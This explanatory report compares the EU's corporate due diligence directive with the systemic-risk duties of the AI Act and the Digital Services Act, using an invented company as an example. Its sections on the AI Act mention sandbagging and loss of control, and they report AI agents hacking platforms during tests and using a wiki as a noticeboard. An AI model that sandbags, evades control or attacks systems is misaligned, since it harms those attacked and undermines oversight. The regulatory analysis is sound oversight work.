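# EU corporate due diligence law and the systemic-risk duties of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

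## What are the three laws, and whom do they bind?

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are EU laws that require large companies to look for harm their business may cause and take steps to reduce it. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022 and the other two on 13 June 2024. The CSDDD is company-level law because a company must examine its whole business, along with its subsidiaries and suppliers. The AI Act and the DSA are product-level law. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) attaches duties to a particular model, and the DSA's strictest rules apply to a particular online service with a very large audience.

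### The problem behind each law

A European retailer may buy indirectly from a mine that employs children or a factory that poisons a river without ever having checked. EU law long relied mainly on requiring large companies to report on such effects, in the hope that investors would react. France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 went further and obliged their largest companies to act on harm in their supply chains. The CSDDD (*Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) extends that approach to the whole Union. It requires due diligence, the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, ends and remedies harm to people and the environment linked to its business. The directive's term for such harm is "adverse impact", and an annex ties the term to human rights and environmental treaties. The annex covers subjects ranging from child labour and the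 conduct of private security guards to mercury and hazardous waste.

Most of the AI Act regulates, in the words of the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), "by risk and use case". Software that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk because of what it is used for. But a model that can draft a contract, write code and tutor a child has no single use to classify. Thousands of other companies may build products on it, and a flaw or dangerous ability in the model can appear in all of those products. The developer that trained the model is usually best placed to find the fault. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those "with systemic risk", which in this Act means models with high-impact capabilities.

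Older EU rules for online platforms dealt mostly with single items. A platform that learned of an unlawful post had to remove it or risk liability. Such rules do little about harm that comes from the design of a service. For example, a recommendation algorithm can steer teenagers towards material on self-harm even if each post is lawful. The DSA therefore also requires the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term the AI Act uses with a different meaning. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, a press release of 31 August 2026, lists the risks under the DSA: the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

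### One directive and two regulations

The AI Act and the DSA are regulations, which work much like ordinary statutes for the whole Union. They bind companies from the dates set in their own texts, without needing national laws to implement them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and closes with the standard formula, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

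The CSDDD is a directive, "addressed to the Member States" in the words of its final article. A directive requires the 27 member states to achieve a result by a deadline but leaves them to pass the laws that do so, a step known as transposition. Strictly speaking, a company can therefore breach only the national law that transposes the CSDDD, such as the Irish or German statute, and it will answer to a national authority for doing so.

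If a national parliament misses the deadline for turning the directive into national law, the directive does not bind the companies in its jurisdiction, because under settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. The Commission can take the member state to court, but not the company. National statutes may also differ where the directive leaves room, on matters such as penalties and court procedure. Neither problem arises in the same form under the AI Act or the DSA.

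| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Who supervises | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDDD (directive) | The company, for its own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners in the chain of activities | EU company: more than 5,000 employees and more than EUR 1.5 billion turnover worldwide. Non-EU company: more than EUR 1.5 billion turnover in the EU | National authorities | Not yet: transposition by 26 July 2028, application from 26 July 2029 |
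| AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models (regulation) | The developer of a general-purpose model; extra duties if the model has systemic risk | For the extra duties: high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute | The Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| DSA, rules for very large services (regulation) | The provider of a designated platform or search engine | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and designation by the Commission | The Commission, with the national coordinator | Four months after the Commission notifies each designation |

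The triggers measure different things, so the three groups of companies only partly overlap. A carmaker with no AI model or online platform of its own can fall under the CSDDD alone. A charity runs Wikipedia, which has been a very large online platform under the DSA since 2023.

### The CSDDD's thresholds and dates

The CSDDD covers an EU company only if it meets both a staff threshold and a turnover threshold. Companies from outside the EU face no staff threshold, and only their net turnover generated in the EU counts, so a foreign company with huge sales at home but modest sales in the EU is not covered. The amending directive known as Omnibus I raised the thresholds to their present levels in February 2026.

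The directive applies to a corporate group's ultimate parent if the group reaches the thresholds on a consolidated basis, even if the parent does not reach them alone. A group therefore cannot avoid the directive by splitting itself up. A parent that only holds shares and takes no management decisions may ask the supervisor for an exemption, provided that an EU subsidiary takes over its duties, but it remains jointly liable if the subsidiary fails to meet them. Franchising and licensing businesses have a lower threshold (more than EUR 75 million in royalties and EUR 275 million in turnover). This probably does not ordinarily cover firms that license AI models, because the agreements must ensure a common identity, a common business concept and uniform business methods, as in a restaurant chain.

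The directive applies to a company only once it has met the conditions in two consecutive financial years, and stops applying only after the company has failed to meet them for two. For non-EU companies, the relevant turnover is that of the year before the last financial year. For a non-EU group whose financial year ends in December, whether the directive applies on 26 July 2029 therefore depends on its EU turnover in 2027 and, because of the two-year rule, probably in 2026 as well. Sales that companies are making now may therefore affect whether the directive applies to them.

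The member state where an EU company has its registered office supervises it. For a non-EU company, the supervisor is the state where it has a branch or, if it has no branch or has branches in several states, the state where its EU turnover is highest. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to tell the Commission which authorities they have chosen. Companies must comply by July 2029, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, a summary of the 2026 changes. The duty to report publicly on due diligence applies to financial years that start on or after 1 January 2030.

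As of late 2026, the CSDDD does not yet bind any company. Any account of its overlap with the AI Act and the DSA is partly a forecast, because national parliaments have until 2028 to write the implementing statutes. The EU has also amended the directive twice since 2024 and could do so again. The overlap still matters now, because companies setting up their risk management for the AI Act and the DSA will want to know whether they must build a second system by 2029. *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a comment from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) in London, warned of "overlapping and potentially conflicting obligations" for large providers of AI systems and called on the Commission to clarify how the laws interact.

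### The AI Act and the DSA already apply

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The developer's headcount, turnover and number of users play no part in that presumption. A developer in California or Beijing that puts its model on the EU market owes the same duties as one in Paris.

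Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It also confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over those models, so a developer does not face 27 national supervisors.

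The DSA's strictest duties apply only to services that have a large audience and that the Commission has designated. A service has four months to comply after designation. The Commission made the first designations in April 2023, and the total had reached 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Roblox, a gaming platform, only just qualified, with about 46.6 million monthly users in the EU.

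ChatGPT was the more surprising designation. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine argued as early as 2023 that a chatbot with web access fits this definition, as they recall in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The Commission now agrees, and treats ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. It supervises the service together with Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. OpenAI reported some 159 million monthly EU users for the search function alone, more than three times the threshold, and has until January 2027 to comply.

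### An invented company

Ostrander, an invented technology group with its headquarters outside the EU, can serve as an example to distinguish the three laws. Its worldwide turnover is EUR 200 billion, of which EUR 40 billion comes from the EU. It has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations and built it into its search engine, which the Commission has designated under the DSA. To train the model, it buys data labelling (tagging and rating the examples from which a model learns) from a contractor in Kenya.

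All three laws reach Ostrander, each for a different reason:

- The AI Act applies because of the model. Its training compute is above the threshold, so Ostrander owes the extra duties for systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, and the AI Office can enforce them today.
- The DSA applies because of the search engine. Ostrander must assess and reduce the systemic risks, in the DSA's sense, that stem from that service.
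- The CSDDD will apply from July 2029 because of the company's sales. Its EU turnover is more than 26 times the threshold. The contractor in Kenya comes into view because the directive's "chain of activities" includes what upstream business partners do towards "the development of the product or the service", and labelling seems to fit those words.

The CSDDD may also bind Ostrander at more than one level. If its Irish subsidiary, for example, has more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above EUR 1.5 billion, the directive covers that subsidiary in its own right as an EU company.

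All three laws could apply to OpenAI. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that OpenAI already had obligations under the AI Act when the DSA designation added a parallel set, and that the two "do not map neatly" onto each other. Whether the CSDDD will also apply depends on the company's EU turnover in the relevant years.

Suppose instead that a small frontier developer, with 300 employees and EUR 100 million in EU sales, trains a model above the compute threshold and sells access to it only to other businesses. It owes the same systemic-risk duties under the AI Act as Ostrander does. It has no designation under the DSA because it runs no public service with 45 million users, and its turnover is far below the CSDDD's threshold. Of the three laws, only the AI Act requires the developer itself to look for catastrophic dangers in the model.

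The CSDDD could still affect such a laboratory indirectly. If Ostrander licensed the laboratory's model for one of its own products, the laboratory would arguably become an upstream business partner, and from 2029 Ostrander would have to take the laboratory's conduct into account. The laboratory would then face questions and contract terms from Ostrander, but no authority would supervise it under the CSDDD.

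## How does the AI Act make model developers manage systemic risk?

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55, which sets out these duties, does not specify how much testing is enough or how small a risk must be before the developer may accept it. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies most of that detail.

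### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those shown by the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The word "specific" excludes some real harms that weak models can also cause, such as inventing a criminal record for a job applicant. Expert help with making a pathogen more contagious probably does depend on advanced capabilities.

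The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from the model's reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use it, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm. Because either is enough, a model with few users can present a systemic risk if its effects could be grave. The rule refers to the market even though it covers risks such as biological weapons, probably because the EU based the Act mainly on its treaty power to regulate the internal market.

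The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Recital 110 of the Act gives examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. The harm need not have happened yet. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in its guide to the Act's terms. A very unlikely event can therefore count if the harm would be severe enough.

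Finally, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which here runs from the developer to the businesses that build products on the model and their customers. A security flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model fits this wording well. The wording applies less clearly to a lone terrorist who uses a model to make one weapon, because the damage could be enormous without passing from product to product. The code's signatories must assess weapons risks regardless, but the code is voluntary and cannot change the Act's definition, whose meaning only the EU courts can settle.

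### Which models carry the extra duties

Article 51 sets out two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of registered users. The Commission's power to decide matters for models that reach frontier performance with unusually little computing power.

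The compute threshold belongs to the first route. Capabilities are hard to measure and developers can argue about benchmarks, but they can count arithmetic operations. Recital 111 therefore calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Suppose the model of Ostrander, the invented technology group, has 400 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens:

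6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the threshold, and Ostrander can calculate this before training starts. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will. Ostrander may therefore have to notify the Commission months before launch.

Ostrander can contest the classification, but it bears the burden of proof. With its notification, it may argue that the model meets the condition but exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, it might show that the training run went badly and the model scores far below the leading ones. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category.

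The procedure differs if the Commission has designated a model by its own decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after that decision and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. Article 52 does not suspend the duties in the meantime.

### The four duties in Article 55

The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or bypass its safeguards.

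The developer must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources. This wording directs the assessment towards effects on the EU as a whole, whereas an ordinary corporate risk register mainly covers threats to the company itself. The duty covers risks from developing the model, placing it on the market and using it, although lawyers disagree about how far it applies before release.

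The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents to include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is awkward to apply to models because it refers to incidents involving AI systems, which are the finished products.

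The last duty is cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The main thing to protect is the file of parameters, because a thief who copied it could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

### The written framework and the choice of risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter's ten commitments centre on a cycle that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer reduces the risk and starts again. The risk that criminals will use Ostrander's model for hacking illustrates the cycle.

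Ostrander begins with a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it will manage systemic risk across its models. The framework must contain:

- the points in development at which Ostrander will run quick tests, for example each time training compute doubles
- the criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous
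- a forecast of when its models will pass the highest level of danger they have reached so far
- the allocation of responsibility for these tasks within the company.

Ostrander must approve the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review the framework at least once a year after that.

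Four risks go on every signatory's list, whatever its model is for:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
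- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion or deception.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a framework text built around the same four categories.

To find further risks, the developer lists candidates under the five protected interests in Article 3(65). The code suggests many, including privacy, public mental health, animal welfare and the concentration of power. The developer then checks each candidate against the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also considers whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, could occur faster than anyone could respond, and would cause damage that is hard to reverse.

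The developer has considerable discretion in this selection. For example, emotional dependence on a chatbot falls under public mental health, but Ostrander could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities because much simpler companion apps cause it too. The AI Office could reply that a more persuasive model makes the problem far worse. Ostrander must describe its selection process to the AI Office, but it makes the first decision itself on any risk outside the four listed ones.

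Hacking is on the mandatory list, so that question does not arise, but Ostrander still has to write scenarios for it. In one, a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and then adapts the attack to several hundred hospitals.

### Testing the model and deciding whether to release it

Ostrander then collects general information about the risk, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models, and tests its own model. To avoid underrating the model, the code requires testers to draw out its abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could, with similar tools and software around it. Testers need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and must guard against sandbagging, where a model performs worse when it detects a test. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

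Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than another model whose risks the developer has already shown to be acceptable. The code also exempts developers that searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

Suppose the testers set up a copy of a medium-sized company's network and tell the model to take it over. Without safeguards, the model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. Ostrander combines this result with its scenarios to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number, but the code also allows a label such as "moderate", so two developers could describe similar dangers in ways that are hard to compare.

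Next comes the decision whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, the framework must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. Ostrander's tiers for hacking could look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do without expert help | What Ostrander's framework then requires |
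|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit flaws that are already public | Refusal training and monitoring of use |
| 2 | Take over a medium-sized company's network in at least one of ten attempts | The same, plus filters that block attack code, and full access only for vetted security firms |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended power grid or hospital network | No release until Ostrander has found and tested stronger safeguards |

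The model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, which puts it in tier 2. Ostrander must also leave a safety margin, because the testers may have missed something, the model may improve after release, and users may find ways around the filters.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a developer must at least set the criteria beforehand, so it cannot relax them just before a launch. But the code allows a developer to update its framework, so Ostrander could raise the threshold for tier 2 before its next model. It would have to record the change and its reasons in a changelog that the AI Office can read, and the Office would then have to decide whether to object.

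### Safeguards, the model report and incidents

The model is not acceptable as tested, so Ostrander adds the safeguards for tier 2 and has the testers attack them. If the filters withstand the attacks well enough, Ostrander repeats the cycle and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. If they do not, Ostrander must hold the model back or restrict access. For a model already on the market, the code provides for withdrawal or recall where necessary.

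Filters would not help if hackers stole the model itself. Ostrander must therefore protect it at least against disloyal insiders and against a criminal team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to EUR 1 million. The code requires protection against a foreign intelligence service, which has far greater resources, only if Ostrander ought to expect an attack from one, as it probably should for a leading model.

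Ostrander records all this in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any reports from outside evaluators. Ostrander must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The code does not require the Office's approval for release, so the public may start using the model before the Office has had time to study the full report.

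For its most capable models, Ostrander must normally send an updated report every six months. It must also monitor how people use the model after release, and the code puts numbers on the Act's phrase "without undue delay":

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
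| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting periods run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. If a criminal group got past Ostrander's filters and used its model to break into a hospital's patient records, Ostrander would have five days to report it. It would also have to reconsider its conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

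### Who has signed the code

Most of the best-known Western developers have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers.

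A developer that does not sign the code of practice still owes every duty in Article 55. It must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its measures with those in the code and explain the differences. In practice, the code is therefore likely to be the benchmark for non-signatories as well.

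According to the European Commission, companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would if they proved compliance another way. But the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could accept that Ostrander followed every step and still find its safeguards inadequate.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

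When the AI Office began enforcement, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports. The Office also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. Members of the public can file complaints, but not about developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

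The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The figure of "more than 30" reported in the press therefore refers to the requests on copyright and transparency, and is weak evidence of how many developers were questioned about systemic risk.

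By then, the Office had more urgent incidents to consider. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German wiki for software developers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Four researchers had found that 3,103 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the wiki as a noticeboard and made 14,666 edits.

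OpenAI filed no formal report, however, about a similar episode involving RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The code closes part of the gap by listing serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. The developer still makes the initial judgment of whether a breach was "serious".

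The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, which would make it less dependent on developers' own reports.

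On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which of them had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission was asking because, although the companies had been filing reports, it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruselas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter deadlines would not fix this weakness in the reporting duty, since the code's periods start only when the developer finds out about an incident.

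Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

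## How does the Digital Services Act make platforms assess systemic risk?

The DSA requires the provider of a very large platform or search engine to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, reduce them, pay an independent auditor to check the work and publish the results. Article 34 sets out the duty to assess and lists four groups of risk, but does not define "systemic risk". Companies have therefore developed their own methods, and in 2026 the Commission fined two of them for assessments it found too weak.

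### The four groups of risk and their sources

Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), every assessment must cover:

- the spread of illegal content, which ranges from terrorist propaganda to counterfeit handbags
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
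- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

Systemic risks can come from a platform's design, how it functions or how people use it. The provider must examine its recommender systems and other algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and conditions and how it enforces them, its advertising systems and its data practices. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. For example, a moderation system that works well in German may miss a lot of hate speech in Maltese.

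A provider cannot leave a harm out of its risk assessment merely because someone else caused it. If fraudsters advertise fake investments on Ostrander's search engine, Ostrander must examine how it approves advertisers and how its systems choose who sees the adverts.

### The yearly cycle

The first assessment is due four months after designation, and later ones are due at least once a year. The provider must also carry out an extra assessment before it introduces a function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The DSA does not define a critical impact, but a programme that pays people to keep searching would probably qualify. The provider must send the extra assessment to the Commission before the launch but does not need the Commission's approval.

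In the assessment, providers must consider how severe and probable each risk is. Recital 79 suggests asking how many people the harm could affect and how difficult it would be to reverse. Under Recital 90, providers should test their assumptions with the groups most affected.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the provider has found. It lists options such as changing the interface, adjusting the recommender system, adding moderators and checking users' ages. The provider must consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, because a measure against one risk can increase another. For example, a filter that removes racist abuse may also delete posts in which victims quote the abuse.

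Under Article 37, an outside auditor must check compliance at least once a year, at the provider's expense. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the auditor must also recommend improvements, and the provider has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

Article 42 requires the provider to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and the provider's response to the audit. The provider may remove confidential information from the public versions, but the Commission and the national coordinator receive the full ones. Because publication waits for the audit, outsiders read the assessments late. Companies published the first ones, due in August 2023, at the end of 2024.

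### What follows from the missing definition

The DSA contains no test comparable to the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities", so each provider must decide for itself when individual harms add up to a systemic risk. If Ostrander's search engine completes the names of 300 private individuals with false accusations, Ostrander could correct them as 300 separate errors or treat them as a systemic risk to privacy that stems from its autocomplete algorithm. The second reading fits Article 34 better because the cause lies in the design, but the article sets no threshold for how many cases are enough.

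The Commission could narrow this discretion with guidelines, but Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, points out that by 2025 it had issued guidelines on mitigating systemic risks only for elections. He sees a constitutional problem, because a line of EU case law that began with the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 bars the legislature from handing broad political discretion to other bodies. The DSA leaves the political question of what counts as damage to civic discourse first to the companies and then to the Commission. Griffin and Fornasari (2025), in *Risky business?*, add that a regulator in this position can ask only whether a company's reading of the law is defensible, not whether it serves the public best.

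The open wording also makes the framework flexible. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where the national coordinators work together, values this flexibility because it helps enforcement keep pace with technology that may harm minors. A closed list drawn up in 2022 could easily have omitted a feature that became popular two years later. But flexibility also creates uncertainty, since a company may not learn that its reading was unacceptable until the Commission investigates it.

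### How companies describe their risks

In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) examined the first two rounds of assessments by social media platforms. Very few of these assessments define systemic risk, and those that do mostly repeat the wording of the DSA. Most companies simply work through the DSA's four groups of risks. Meta added a category for deception and fraud.

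Platforms score risks so differently that their results are hard to compare. In their 2024 reports, Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. The companies also disagree about what makes a harm severe. For instance, X considers how easily someone could remedy it, while TikTok considers which groups of people it affects.

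Most assessments give each risk one rating before safeguards and another after them. Meta's ratings for illegal content, as Watolla reports them, were as follows (a higher tier means a greater risk):

| Risk | Facebook, before safeguards | Facebook, after | Instagram, before safeguards | Instagram, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
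| Infringement of intellectual property | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |

Meta judges that its safeguards reduce the risk from child sexual abuse material on Facebook to tier 2, the same tier as the risk from pirated films. Outsiders have little means of checking such a claim. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD criticised the first assessments for lacking data on whether the measures work. No one can tell whether Meta's tier 2 means more or less risk than the "low" remaining risk that Pinterest reports for illegal content.

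Griffin and Fornasari argue that risk management lets companies present the harm they cause as an outside problem that they protect the public from. Several assessments fit this description. X wrote in 2024 that "bad actors may stay a step ahead" and that many risks on its service extend from offline risks. Booking.com refers to "ill-intended users", and Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, refers to traders outside the EU who do not know European law.

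Other passages, however, attribute risk to the platform itself. In its 2025 assessment, X concedes that its own features, such as anonymous profiles and direct messages, can increase the risk of hate speech. Facebook names excessive removal of lawful posts, which only Facebook itself can cause, as a risk to freedom of expression. The Board quotes both passages as illustrations, so they cannot show which kind of description is more common.

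### What the auditors found

Holznagel (2025) read most of the first-round audit reports, which 19 providers published at the end of 2024, and found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that they seldom showed whether a platform's risk assessment was good. The audits should give readers that information.

The auditors of some of the largest platforms did not audit the most important duties. EY left the main provisions of Articles 34 and 35 out of its audit of Facebook, and KPMG left them out of its audit of TikTok. EY explained that the Commission was investigating and might have evidence that EY lacked. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to leave these provisions out. FTI Consulting, however, audited X despite an investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried out its assessments "in a robust and effective way".

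When auditors did examine risk assessments, they mostly checked procedure. EY looked at how YouTube scored its risks, but apparently did not judge for itself which risks YouTube poses. It also declined to give an opinion on the design and operation of YouTube's algorithms. This is a large omission because recommender systems are among the main sources of risk that providers must examine under Article 34.

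The missing definition of systemic risk also weakens the audits. EY's agreement with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY audited against the text of the DSA and, for unclear terms, used Meta's own definitions where they existed. An auditor working this way cannot tell a company that its idea of systemic risk is too narrow.

Conclusions on individual obligations improved in the second round of audits, published in late 2025. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) report in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that 79% were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. But 19 services received a negative opinion overall, because a single negative conclusion is enough for that. Only Stripchat, a pornographic platform, received a fully positive opinion.

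These percentages are weak evidence that risk management improved. They cover all audited obligations, including simple ones such as providing a contact point. In both years the positive, commented and negative shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, as happened when EY audited Facebook's risk assessment. The percentages also come from employees of KPMG, one of the firms that carry out the audits.

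### The Board's reports

Article 35(2) requires the Board, in cooperation with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The first edition appeared in November 2025. The second, dated 1 July 2026, covers the year to 16 February 2026 and draws on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines.

The 2026 edition focuses most on risks to minors. Grooming, harmful content, unsafe account settings and addictive design are among the most common risks that companies and civil society groups report. The Board adds that a business model built on maximising the time people spend on a service can lead to design choices that worsen these risks. It also describes generative AI as a factor in many risks, from fake product reviews to sexual images of children.

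Neither edition ranks the risks or compares services. Both avoid describing any measure as a "best" or even "good" practice, although Article 35(2) requires the Board to identify best practices. The second edition includes a commitment to identify them in future. It sorts some of the measures by type of service, so a marketplace can see which measures other marketplaces use, but not whether those measures work.

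Watolla calls the first edition a descriptive compilation that adds little to what the companies had already published. Scott (2025) notes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that regulators still depended on companies to flag problems. The second edition is open to much the same criticism.

Watolla's objection that the Board left out foreseeable risks is less convincing. She relies on the Board's statement that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", but this seems to mean that the report describes risks and does not list harm that has already occurred. The 2026 edition supports this reading because it repeats the sentence shortly after distinguishing a risk of harm from actual harm.

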